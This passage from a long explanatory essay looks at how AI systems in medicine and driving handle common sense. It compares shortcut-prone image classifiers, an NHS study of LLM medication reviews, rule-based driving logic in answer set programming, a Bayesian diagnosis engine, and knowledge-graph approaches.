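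The researchers' best evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed how common pneumonia was in the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH but kept the overall rate the same. When the rate was 5 per cent at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which it had never seen. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap in the uneven case is too large to be due to chance.

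This problem was extreme in systems built to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system with 408 COVID-19 images that others had gathered from publications and websites, and images of patients without COVID-19 from the NIH. The system lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain.

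Heat maps of the regions that most affected the output highlighted the left and right markers, among other things. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this with a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input to see whether the output changes as it should. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. A radiologist knows that an "R" on the film marks the patient's right side and has nothing to do with infection. Anyone else could learn this from a one-sentence explanation, but the training data didn't contain one.

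Testing at another hospital exposes many shortcuts, but not all. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier could learn to look for the tube, which would work at any hospital on images taken after treatment. In an emergency department, it could miss patients who still needed a diagnosis.

Better data helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in *COVIDx*, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, shortcuts are not unique to COVID-19, and more data does not necessarily remove them, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out.

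### Medication reviews in the NHS

Current language models can explain why asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a model applies its knowledge to real patients. The model checked whether each patient's medicines were still safe and suitable. This requires reading the patient's history much as a diagnosis does, although it is not diagnosis in the narrow sense.

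The researchers had the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, and chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred had triggered a standard prescribing warning, for example because they had a peptic ulcer and were taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Another hundred had no warning but were similar to the first hundred in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their GP. The last hundred came from the wider group without warnings, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers dropped 23 patients because of poor data, leaving 277.

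The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It received each patient's coded history in date order and had to list any problems and propose what to do. It could not look anything up or request more information. An experienced clinician then judged its answers.

The clinician found problems that needed action in 206 patients, and the model flagged all 206. It also correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71 patients. But it correctly identified all the problems in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. Its whole answer was therefore right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9 per cent.

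The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients. They classed 25, or 14 per cent, as factual errors, such as calling the heart drug Monomil XL an opioid. They attributed the other 153, or 86 per cent, to poor reasoning about context:

| Contextual failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without finding out more | 51 | Withholding a specialist's drug without consulting the specialist |
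| Applying a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a very frail woman |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as an accidental duplicate |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

A 56-year-old woman took 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model recommended stopping the smaller tablet. For another woman, who took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of a similar drug, the model suggested switching to one 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

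A frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model treated the missing drugs as omissions and recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought restarting them might suit a younger, stronger patient, but that stopping them had probably been appropriate end-of-life planning.

The model's instructions had covered both situations. They stated that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose and that very frail patients may not need preventive medicines, but the model did not apply these facts. Brachman and Levesque emphasise this difference between having a fact and using it at the right moment.

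The instructions may also have caused some of the failures. They required a specific action that would remove the danger, and a referral to a specialist counted only if the model also said what needed to happen. When the model recommended withholding methotrexate, an arthritis drug, the clinician objected that the model should have involved the rheumatologist first. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that asking for decisive answers may have contributed to the overconfidence.

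The split between 86 and 14 per cent also depends on how the researchers sorted the cases. Patients on methotrexate normally need folic acid as well, and when the model did not flag that it was missing, the researchers counted this as overconfidence. They classed a wrong dosing rule for apixaban, a blood thinner, as a guideline that did not suit the patient. Both could count as errors of medical knowledge. Still, 64 failures would have to change category before factual errors made up half the total, so the main finding probably holds.

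There are larger reasons for caution. A single clinician judged the model's answers and could see them while doing so, which may have encouraged agreement. The model was also inconsistent. In repeat runs on patients it had not originally flagged, it flagged them 37 per cent of the time. It was never the strongest model available, and it is now more than a year old. The clinician expected that following the model's advice unchecked would have caused no harm in 48.3 per cent of the failures, mild harm in 43.5 per cent and moderate harm in 7.5 per cent. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart drug immediately without finding out why the patient took it, could have caused severe harm.

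### Evidence from newer models and working clinics

Newer models make similar mistakes. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2, attributed 35 to 48 per cent of leading models' errors to neglecting details of the case or failing to combine them. Another 22 to 32 per cent came from applying guidelines too broadly, while invented facts and gaps in knowledge caused at most 8 per cent each. In *RxEval* (2026), which tested prescribing, frontier models overlooked an allergy stated in the record or failed to infer from blood tests that a patient's kidneys were impaired. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), neurologists found that a model's mistakes tended to involve details such as which drugs the patient was taking at the time and which were available locally.

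The evidence from cancer care is more mixed. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reported that during the initial work-up, models omitted 33.4 per cent of the necessary decisions and got only 0.3 per cent wrong. In staging, which classifies how far a cancer has spread, the error rate was 48.2 per cent and omissions were rare. Staging follows detailed specialist criteria, so those errors are hard to attribute to a lack of common sense.

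Omissions are also hard to interpret. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured the potential for harm in AI advice on cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the advice had potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. A model may leave out a test because it lacks the relevant medical knowledge or because it missed the detail that made the test necessary, and counting omissions doesn't show which of these happened.

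In 2024, a language model advised staff at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya through the electronic record. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found invented content in 3.4 per cent. The model's guidance followed local guidelines in 99 per cent of records, but 115 records, or 7.8 per cent, contained actively harmful advice. Only 14 records departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 followed them. This fits the NHS finding that a model can identify the standard treatment and still advise a patient badly.

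*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that harmful advice most often recommended an unsuitable medicine and next most often omitted an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59 per cent of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting injury to patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics feedback from a language model, and the workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients.

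A tool that sometimes gives harmful advice can still improve care overall. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, and clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, a later randomised trial of more than 9,600 Kenyan patients found that an AI tool was safe and improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, ReachMD reported. In all these clinics a person saw the patient and could reject the advice, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models would do on their own.

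### Which failures concern common sense?

Many of these failures are not failures of common sense, if common sense means what nearly every adult knows. Anyone could doubt the asthma rule, but it took doctors to explain it. In the NHS study, the clearest failures of common sense are mistakes that an outsider could spot once someone had explained the medical terms. The model recommended stopping one woman's contraceptive, which would have left her without protection while she discussed alternatives. For a patient at risk of ulcers, it recommended stopping ibuprofen and, at the same time, starting a drug to protect the stomach from ibuprofen. In both cases, as in MYCIN's advice on cholera, the separate facts are right but the plan makes no sense.

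Perhaps ten of the study's 45 published vignettes are of this kind. The researchers chose the vignettes to illustrate every type of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common such mistakes are.

Other failures involve knowledge that is common only within a profession. A prescription checker described in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) flagged saline prescriptions for hospital patients as having no medical reason. Nurses use saline to flush drips and dissolve drugs, but package inserts do not list those uses as treatments. Like Lenat's facts about everyday life, this knowledge is hard for a model to learn because the people who have it seldom write it down.

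Missing records are a different problem, although common sense can help with them. One NHS patient with type 1 diabetes had no insulin listed in her GP record, and the model recommended starting it urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it somewhere. The clinician thought a hospital was supplying it. The model had no access to the hospital's records, but it could have inferred that they probably existed.

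*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI tools* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) predicts that failure to find the relevant patient data will limit clinical tools more than invented facts will. A system can also fail to ask for the information it needs. In the simulated examinations reported in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025), the best model's accuracy fell from 69 per cent when it was given all the information to 35 per cent when it had to request it.

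Much of the rest is ordinary clinical judgement. The model recommended a new drug for an 82-year-old woman with severe hypertension, while the clinician worried that lower blood pressure would make her more likely to fall. Reasonable doctors could disagree about that. The clinician also disagreed with the standard prescribing warnings in 22 of 73 cases, so rules written by experts also handle context poorly.

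### Comparison with clinicians

Doctors in the NHS study did not do the same reviews independently, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. The researchers estimated that 41.5 per cent of patients with no standard warning had a medication problem that needed action, which shows that existing care leaves many problems in place. They also note that the NHS lacks the capacity to carry out all the reviews it plans, so a shortage of time may explain much of this.

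*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared an AI system's errors about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, with experts' disagreements on the same questions. The errors were about as frequent as the disagreements but more often clinically significant (33 of 57 errors, compared with 12 of 64 disagreements). However, a disagreement is not necessarily an error, and in 11 further cases the system was right and the reference answer was wrong.

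Doctors and models also make mistakes for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that doctors can be swayed by fatigue and by diagnoses they have seen recently, while models may change their answers when the same information is reordered. Both can fixate on a first impression, though not necessarily with the same patients. A doctor and a model can catch each other's errors if they make them on different patients. But they may miss the same things if the model has learned doctors' habits from medical texts. A hospital can find out only by testing both on the same cases.

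## The case for writing common sense down as explicit knowledge

In the NHS study, the model's instructions included the fact that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose, yet the model still mistook a combined dose for a duplicate. Some researchers see mistakes like this as a reason to base decisions on written knowledge instead of learned networks. A rule-based program applies a rule whenever its conditions hold, so it cannot overlook the rule about tablets if it contains it. If the program makes a mistake, an engineer can find the faulty rule or input and correct it without affecting the rest.

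Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas have made this case for driving since 2021. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) observed that human drivers recognise their surroundings by matching patterns and then decide what to do by reasoning. They think machine learning suits recognition and written commonsense rules suit decisions, and they blame the slow arrival of fully self-driving cars on using machine learning for both. Unlike the Cyc team, which set out to write down common sense in general, the Dallas group wants to cover only driving, where it thinks people use fairly few rules. The group concludes that its system would in theory never make a wrong decision as long as its rules and input are correct. The main question is whether anyone can meet those two conditions on a real road.

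### A logic language for rules with exceptions

The Dallas group writes its rules in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language suited to default rules. An ASP program consists of facts and rules. A solver looks for the program's answer sets, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) defines as consistent collections of statements that satisfy all the rules.

Suppose a car approaches a junction and its camera reports a green light, perhaps because low sun is shining into the lamps. Other cars are streaming across the junction from the left. A person would suspect that her own light was red. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, gives a rule for this case, and a simplified ASP version with an exception added might read:

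```
red_light :- at_junction, cross_traffic, not directed.
directed  :- officer_in_junction.
stop      :- red_light.
stop      :- cross_traffic.
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line therefore means that the light is red if the car is at a junction and traffic is crossing, unless someone is directing that traffic. A "not" condition holds whenever the program cannot derive the statement that follows "not". This makes the first line a default rule, because the program works as if nobody is directing traffic until it has evidence of an officer.

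The solver checks a candidate answer set by assuming it is right. It deletes any rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, and drops the "not" conditions from the remaining rules because they hold. The candidate is an answer set if the facts and simplified rules then lead to exactly the statements it contains. When the only facts are that the car is at a junction and traffic is crossing, the only answer set contains those facts, "red_light" and "stop".

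If the camera also detects a police officer in the junction, the statement "directed" follows, the solver deletes the first rule, and "red_light" drops out of the answer set. The program withdraws a conclusion because of a new fact, without anyone rewriting a rule or retraining a network. The last line still makes the car wait, since doubt about the light does not make it safe to drive into moving traffic.

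Some programs have several answer sets, for example when a car facing a blocked lane can either wait or go round. ASP lets the programmer state preferences between answer sets or forbid a combination.

### The AUTO-DISCERN design

AUTO-DISCERN takes a snapshot of the scene about once a second. Learned networks are supposed to turn the snapshot into facts, such as the car's speed and lane, the position and likely path of each object, and the signs and lights in view. The navigation system adds an intent, such as moving into the left lane. The rules then select an action, such as braking or changing lanes.

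In 2021 the catalogue held 35 rules. For each action, default rules set out when the car should consider it, and exceptions block it when it would be unsafe. For example, the car considers moving left if something is in its way, but an exception blocks the move if the left lane is not clear.

Many ASP solvers begin by copying each rule for every object it could apply to, which can make the program grow exponentially. Kothawade and colleagues instead use s(CASP), a solver that starts from a question and works backwards to the facts that would answer it. The chain of steps also serves as an explanation, which software can translate into ordinary language (*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, 2025). In one example, the car moves left because it intends to merge and there is no evidence of anything in the left lane. Such a log would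 help outsiders explain Waymo's freeway incidents.

Rules can also catch some perception errors. A piece of tape can make a network read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. AUTO-DISCERN uses the lower of the speed read from the sign and a reasonable speed for the surroundings, so the car would not do 85 in a city. This rule does not correct readings that are too low, so a car that misread 85 as 35 on an open highway would use 35.

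The published test was very small. Kothawade and colleagues took frames from KITTI, a collection of recordings from real streets, and labelled them by hand, which removed the perception errors a real car would have to handle. They reported how long the program took on 24 frames, but not how often it chose well. The average time ranged from about 0.1 seconds on a campus to 0.4 in a city. The slowest frame took nearly 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 12 metres. They also wrote that the system decided correctly in every situation they tried where a learned system had failed, but did not say how many there were. In later work, the same group called these evaluations ad hoc.

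### Correcting the cameras by watching other drivers

In that later work, *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rules more narrowly. They left a learned system in place and used rules only to check whether its detections made sense given how other cars behaved. They tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, with traffic lights that the detector misread and obstacles that it missed.

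Neural networks first turn images from six cameras into a map of the area seen from above, then classify what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lane. If at least two vehicles close to each other do the same thing within 20 seconds, the software records a collective behaviour. It then applies rules to check whether that behaviour conflicts with the detector's report. There is a conflict if the detector reports a green light but cars are crossing in front of it. If the detector reports a clear road but a group of cars changes lane, that suggests an obstacle, unless a nearby intersection would explain the manoeuvre. Whenever the rules and the detector disagree, the system follows the rules. The rules are written in Prolog, an older logic language, and the researchers plan to move to ASP.

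The table gives the share of frames in which each version judged the light correctly. The second column, the share of frames in which the light really was red, can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Simulated town and traffic | Light was red | Detector alone correct | Detector with rules correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 56% | 48% | 95% |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 24% | 76% | 84% |
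| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 78% | 24% | 67% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50% | 51% | 84% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 56% | 41% | 55% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 81% | 26% | 81% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 68% | 35% | 41% |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 32% | 63% | 69% |

The rules helped in every recording, by 5 to 56 percentage points according to the researchers. (For the first recording they give 85 per cent, but their own precision and recall imply the 95 per cent that Kimbrell had reported a year earlier.) But the detector was remarkably bad. It found only 5 to 41 per cent of the red lights, partly because of weather that was missing from its training data. In three of the eight recordings, a program that always reported a red light, though useless for driving, would have been right more often than the detector and rules together. The rules can clearly improve on a failing detector, but how much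 they would add to a good one is still unknown.

In the obstacle tests, the detector alone found a stopped vehicle blocking the lane in 23 to 93 per cent of frames, depending on how much of it the traffic hid, while the system with rules found it in every frame. This perfect score follows from the choice of recordings, because every frame contained an obstruction and there was always a group of cars changing lane to avoid it. The recordings also included no clear road on which the rules could have raised a false alarm.

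A harder test involved animals on the road. The detector had seen no animals in training and, on its own, found none of them. This time the rules ran only when the network's uncertainty was high, and the system detected the animal in 29 per cent of the relevant frames in one town and 33 per cent in another, without false alarms. Most misses happened because the uncertainty estimate was too low to trigger the rules.

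### Keeping probabilities apart from language

Written knowledge has a longer record in medicine. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, note that in 1972 a simple probability model beat senior surgeons at diagnosing acute abdominal pain. They think such programs never caught on because clinicians had to enter each case in the program's own vocabulary, not because of poor reasoning. Language models can now translate between patient and program, so the researchers built MoBayes, in which a language model handles the conversation and a separate engine makes the diagnosis.

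The engine uses a table that lists how common each disease is and how often patients with that disease have each symptom. It picks a question, the language model puts it to the patient in ordinary words, and the language model then turns the reply into a value, such as "fever: yes", with a confidence weight. It never sees the probabilities. The engine updates them as follows:

$$b_{\text{new}}(d) \propto b(d)\,\bigl[\,c\,P(v \mid d) + (1-c)\,\bigr]$$

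Here $b(d)$ is the current probability of disease $d$, $P(v \mid d)$ is how often patients with that disease have the value $v$, and $c$ is the confidence weight, which is 1 for a clear "yes" and 0.5 for "I think so".

Suppose the engine gives pneumonia a probability of 30 per cent and bronchitis 70 per cent, and that fever occurs in 80 per cent of pneumonia cases and 20 per cent of bronchitis cases. If the patient clearly reports a fever, the engine multiplies 0.3 by 0.8 and 0.7 by 0.2, which gives 0.24 and 0.14, so the probability of pneumonia rises to 63 per cent. If the patient only thinks she had a fever, the multipliers become 0.9 and 0.6, and the probability of pneumonia rises to 39 per cent.

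The engine chooses its next question by calculating how much each possible answer would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, weighted by how likely that answer is. It gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a set threshold, and gives none if that doesn't happen within a fixed number of questions. A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer but more reliable diagnoses. With one of the language models, for instance, raising it from zero to 0.95 increased accuracy on the diagnosed patients from 74 to 97 per cent, but reduced the share of patients who got a diagnosis from 100 to 58 per cent.

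Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on 50 simulated patients, using GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, as its language part. MoBayes's first diagnosis was right for 78 per cent of them. Of six large language models working alone, the best two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each right for 60 per cent and cost at least 14 times as much per patient. On 100 cases from a benchmark built on medical exam questions, MoBayes scored 70 per cent, while one version of a rival system made of several language model agents scored 80 per cent.

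Much of the lead over the large models came from data. The engine's table was built from about a million synthetic records of the same kind as the test patients, which the models working alone did not have. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had GPT-5.4 fill in the table from its own medical knowledge. MoBayes with the small model then got 70 per cent right, compared with 72 for GPT-5.4 alone and 52 for the small model alone. With Google's models, the corresponding figures were 64 for MoBayes, 70 for the large model alone and 62 for the small model alone.

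The researchers conclude that the advantage comes from the architecture, not better information. Their numbers support only the narrower claim that an explicit engine can bring a cheap model close to an expensive one. In Google's case, the gain over the cheap model was also a single patient.

Even the fairer comparison favoured the engine in one respect. The engine assumes that symptoms are independent once the disease is known, and the researchers generated the patients by drawing each symptom independently. Real symptoms come in groups. In the example above, suppose that chills have the same frequencies as fever and that nearly everyone with one also has the other. Learning that a patient with fever also has chills would then add almost no information, but the engine would raise the probability of pneumonia from 63 to 87 per cent.

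A sample conversation shows the same weakness. The patient had chest pain from a collapsed lung, and the engine reached the right diagnosis with 99.9 per cent confidence. Along the way it asked what colour the patient's rash was, though nobody had mentioned a rash. It also asked whether the patient was a former smoker, four questions after being told that the patient smoked. Each question made sense as a calculation over the table, but the table contained medical knowledge without the everyday knowledge around it, such as the fact that a current smoker is not a former one.

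### Asking which disease explains the symptoms

A disease can be likely without being the reason the patient feels ill. An elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, a lung disease common among smokers, but angina is a better explanation for those symptoms. Jonathan Richens, Ciarán Lee and Saurabh Johri (2020) built a system around this distinction in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*. The system estimates how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a disease were removed and everything else stayed the same.

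One of their measures, expected disablement, can be written as the probability that the patient has the disease, multiplied by the number of symptoms that removing it would then be expected to clear up. Suppose the smoker has a 50 per cent chance of emphysema and a 30 per cent chance of angina. If removing emphysema would clear up 0.1 symptoms on average and removing angina would clear up two, emphysema scores 0.05 and angina scores 0.6. The causal ranking therefore puts angina first, even though emphysema is more probable.

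Richens and colleagues compared the two rankings on 1,671 written cases, using the same disease model for both. The ranking by probability did about as well as the average doctor in a group of 44, while the causal ranking placed in the top quarter. Written cases are tidier than those of real patients, and much stronger diagnostic systems have appeared since 2020. The result still matters here because the gain came from using the same knowledge in a better way. The method needs an explicit model of which diseases cause which symptoms, since records of what occurs together are not enough to work out what would happen if one disease were absent. The records behind the asthma finding had a similar limit.

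### Risk models that a clinician can edit

Some models learn from data but keep what they learn in a form that people can read and change. An additive risk model gives every input its own term and adds the terms up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{asthma}) + f_3(\text{blood urea}) + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the risk of death. Training determines each term, which can follow any curve, so the risk may stay flat until age 65 and then climb. A clinician can look at the curve for age on its own, because age's effect on the total does not depend on the other inputs. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, and people can still view each of these terms as a coloured grid. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on pneumonia patients was of this type.

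Suppose a patient without asthma has an 11 per cent risk of dying, which corresponds to a total of −2.1, and the model has learned an asthma term of −0.6. For an otherwise identical patient with asthma, the total is −2.7 and the risk is 6 per cent. Without retraining the model, a clinician who sees the term can set it to zero, which brings the risk back to 11 per cent, or to +0.4, which raises it to 15 per cent.

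The clinician has to choose the new value by judgement, because the data that produced the wrong term cannot be used to find the right one. An edit may also miss part of the error if, for example, the records include inhaler prescriptions. Some of the misleading effect of asthma may then be in the inhaler term, where a reviewer is less likely to look for it. The approach suits tables of ages and blood tests but does not work directly on X-rays, because a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for each of a million pixels.

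### What knowledge graphs add to language models

Several recent studies have tested whether language models, which already hold a great deal of medical knowledge, diagnose better when they are also given it in writing. The studies compare a model's performance with and without a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked pairs, such as a disease and one of its symptoms. *MedKGI* (2025) reports a significant drop in diagnostic accuracy without the graph. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), a model that relied on its own knowledge ranked the right disease first only 14 per cent of the time, and adding both a graph and a component that proposes possible diseases improved this result.

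The graph's contribution looks smaller in other studies, which compared it with simpler kinds of help. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) used 200 cases in which evidence arrives over time. One model got 75.5 per cent right when it could follow linked pages of medical knowledge and 63.0 per cent without them. It got 64.0 per cent with random pages, 67.0 with keyword search and 72.0 with a stronger search method. The content of the pages clearly mattered, since random pages hardly helped, but ordinary search produced most of the gain and the links added the last 3.5 points.

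*GraphDx* (2026) includes a control that few other studies have, a version of the system in which the language model made up its own summary of a graph from the conversation so far. This raised its score from 7.51 to 8.00, and a real graph raised it to 8.39. More than half of the improvement therefore came from making the model organise information it already had. Scores varied a lot between cases compared with these differences.

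A graph can be a poor substitute for text. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, three clinicians judged answers to 250 questions that patients might ask after surgery, without knowing which system had written them. Answers that drew on a graph alone were accurate 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for ordinary text search. Combining search with the graph raised accuracy to 96.8 per cent, a gain of only five answers. The questions were about aftercare, not diagnosis, but the results suggest that much useful advice does not fit into a graph's linked pairs.

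Models also have to learn how to use what they can look up. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o access to disease profiles, patient records and medical papers, and its accuracy on common diseases rose only from 18.8 to 24.0 per cent. They then trained another model to decide what to search for and when, and it reached 42.2 per cent. The written knowledge was the same before and after training, so most of the improvement came from learning. The trained model's advantage over untrained search was about 30 per cent on cases from the collections it had trained on and about 10 per cent on cases from elsewhere. In a separate test of 150 real cases, doctors' accuracy rose from 45.6 to 69.1 per cent when they used the system. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and stronger models may need less help or make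 better use of it.

### Can anyone write down enough exceptions?

Stankovic accepts that a program can guarantee a written constraint, such as never sending a police car the wrong way down a one-way street, but he argues that adding every constraint one can think of "does not scale". AUTO-DISCERN's catalogue of 35 rules, for example, relies on a much longer list that nobody has written. Its lane-change rule sensibly tells the car to go round an object that it cannot drive over, but someone has to specify which objects those are. A car can drive over an empty plastic bag but not a bag of cement, and for a cardboard box it depends on what is inside.

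Supporters can reply that default rules do not need a complete list of exceptions, since a program acts on the general rule until someone adds an exception. Designers also know which cases their rules cover. Stankovic's example is a system that watches over an elderly person living alone. Its designers can write rules for the most common emergencies first and add rarer ones over time. With a learned network, they would have to run tests to find out which emergencies it covers. Knowing what the rules cover helps designers plan, but it does not help a person who has an emergency the rules leave out.

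A better reply is that one rule can replace a long list of objects. The rule about cars that change lane together works whether they are avoiding a sofa, a moose or a burst water main, because it relies on how people respond to an obstacle and not on what the obstacle is. The case for written rules in driving depends largely on how many such rules exist, and so far the Dallas group has tested only a few.

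Sensible rules can also conflict. In the case behind Waymo's school bus recall, the software put not blocking a bus ahead of waiting for it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys attempts to express traffic law in logic and describes the rulebook, which ranks rules by priority. With a rulebook, Waymo's engineers could have read the ranking before release, but they would still have had to notice that it was wrong for a stopped school bus. A set of 35 rules contains 595 pairs that might conflict and a set of 100 contains 4,950, and the right order for a pair may change with the situation.

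### What happens when the input is wrong?

A rule engine reasons from whatever facts it receives, so an error in perception can lead to a wrong decision even when every reasoning step is valid. The best measurement of how often this happens comes from MoBayes. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 cases, across six language models, in which the system committed to a wrong diagnosis. In 41 of them, the engine had received more than two symptoms that the patient did not have, and in four it had received the wrong value for a symptom that the patient did have. In another 16, the table could not reliably separate the diseases even with perfect information. In the remaining 22, the engine had adequate knowledge and no detectable input errors.

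About half the mistakes therefore began before any medical reasoning. Some of the false symptoms came from the simulated patients, which were also language models and sometimes invented answers, so the share might differ with real patients, though they also misremember and misunderstand questions.

The reply is that written knowledge can check input as well as use it, as with the speed sign and the traffic light. Such checks require independent evidence. On an empty road at night, no other drivers are present to reveal an undetected pedestrian by how they behave. Other drivers can also be wrong, and the Dallas software needs a group of only two to infer something about the road. Robotaxis from the same fleet can make the same mistake together, as when three Waymo cars entered a closure on US 101, and a car that relied on the others' behaviour might follow them.

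MoBayes is similarly limited, because its engine cannot use anything the patient volunteers outside the current question and cannot diagnose a disease missing from its table. If a patient answering a question about fever adds that she returned from Ghana last week, she has given a doctor an important clue, but the engine would not use it unless a later question covered travel.

### Who keeps the knowledge up to date?

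Driving rules would take work to maintain as well as to write. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a driver's legal duties depend on the situation and the jurisdiction. Kothawade and colleagues think this favours their system, because a learned system may need retraining before it can drive in another country. Theirs would still have to learn to recognise unfamiliar signs, but otherwise it would need only some new rules. Similarly, a hospital could adapt MoBayes to its own patients by replacing the table.

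MoBayes also provides some evidence that such a replacement involves matching vocabulary. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a table for the same 18 diseases, listing 160 and 89 features respectively. Only 45 features had the same name in both tables, and for those the two models gave very similar probabilities, with a correlation of 0.93. But when the researchers tested each table on patients generated from the other, accuracy fell from 70 to 52 per cent for GPT-5.4's table and from 64 to 42 per cent for Gemini's. Many of the features in those patients had names that were missing from the table being tested. A hospital merging two sets of records would also have to match their vocabulary.

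Language models have at least made rules easy to write. Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, had Claude write more than a thousand driving rules, such as slowing down when crossing traffic is hidden from view. They kept about a hundred, mostly because the CARLA simulator could not represent the rest, such as rules about horns and flashing lights. The published results measure how well the car steered round bends, so nobody yet knows whether the hundred rules made it safer. The researchers also weighted safety against other goals for city streets, and they expect motorways to need different weights.

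Because that system writes its rules in advance, people can read and correct them before the car uses them. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026), a language model proposes three to six new ASP rules for each camera frame, and a solver combines them with a fixed set. The new rules could cover situations that no one foresaw. But each exists for only a fraction of a second, which is too short for anyone to review it, so engineers could find a bad rule only after the car had acted on it.

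## The case for learning common sense from broad data

Written rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated. Supporters of learning from broad data argue that text, images and video already contain most everyday knowledge, so a model trained on enough of them can apply it to a road or a patient it has never seen. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fallen tree across a car's lane. The car's training recordings may not include one, but a model that has learned from other sources what a blocked lane is and what a dashed centre line permits can still infer that the car should change lanes.

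The chip maker NVIDIA, which develops models of this kind, argues that to handle rare events a car must reason about cause and effect as well as detect objects and predict their motion. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) prefers a few large models because they let "the data, rather than brittle human priors" determine what matters. The company's best example is in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, and a system that looks only for free space would drive past the flames. A model with broad knowledge can prompt the car to turn round.

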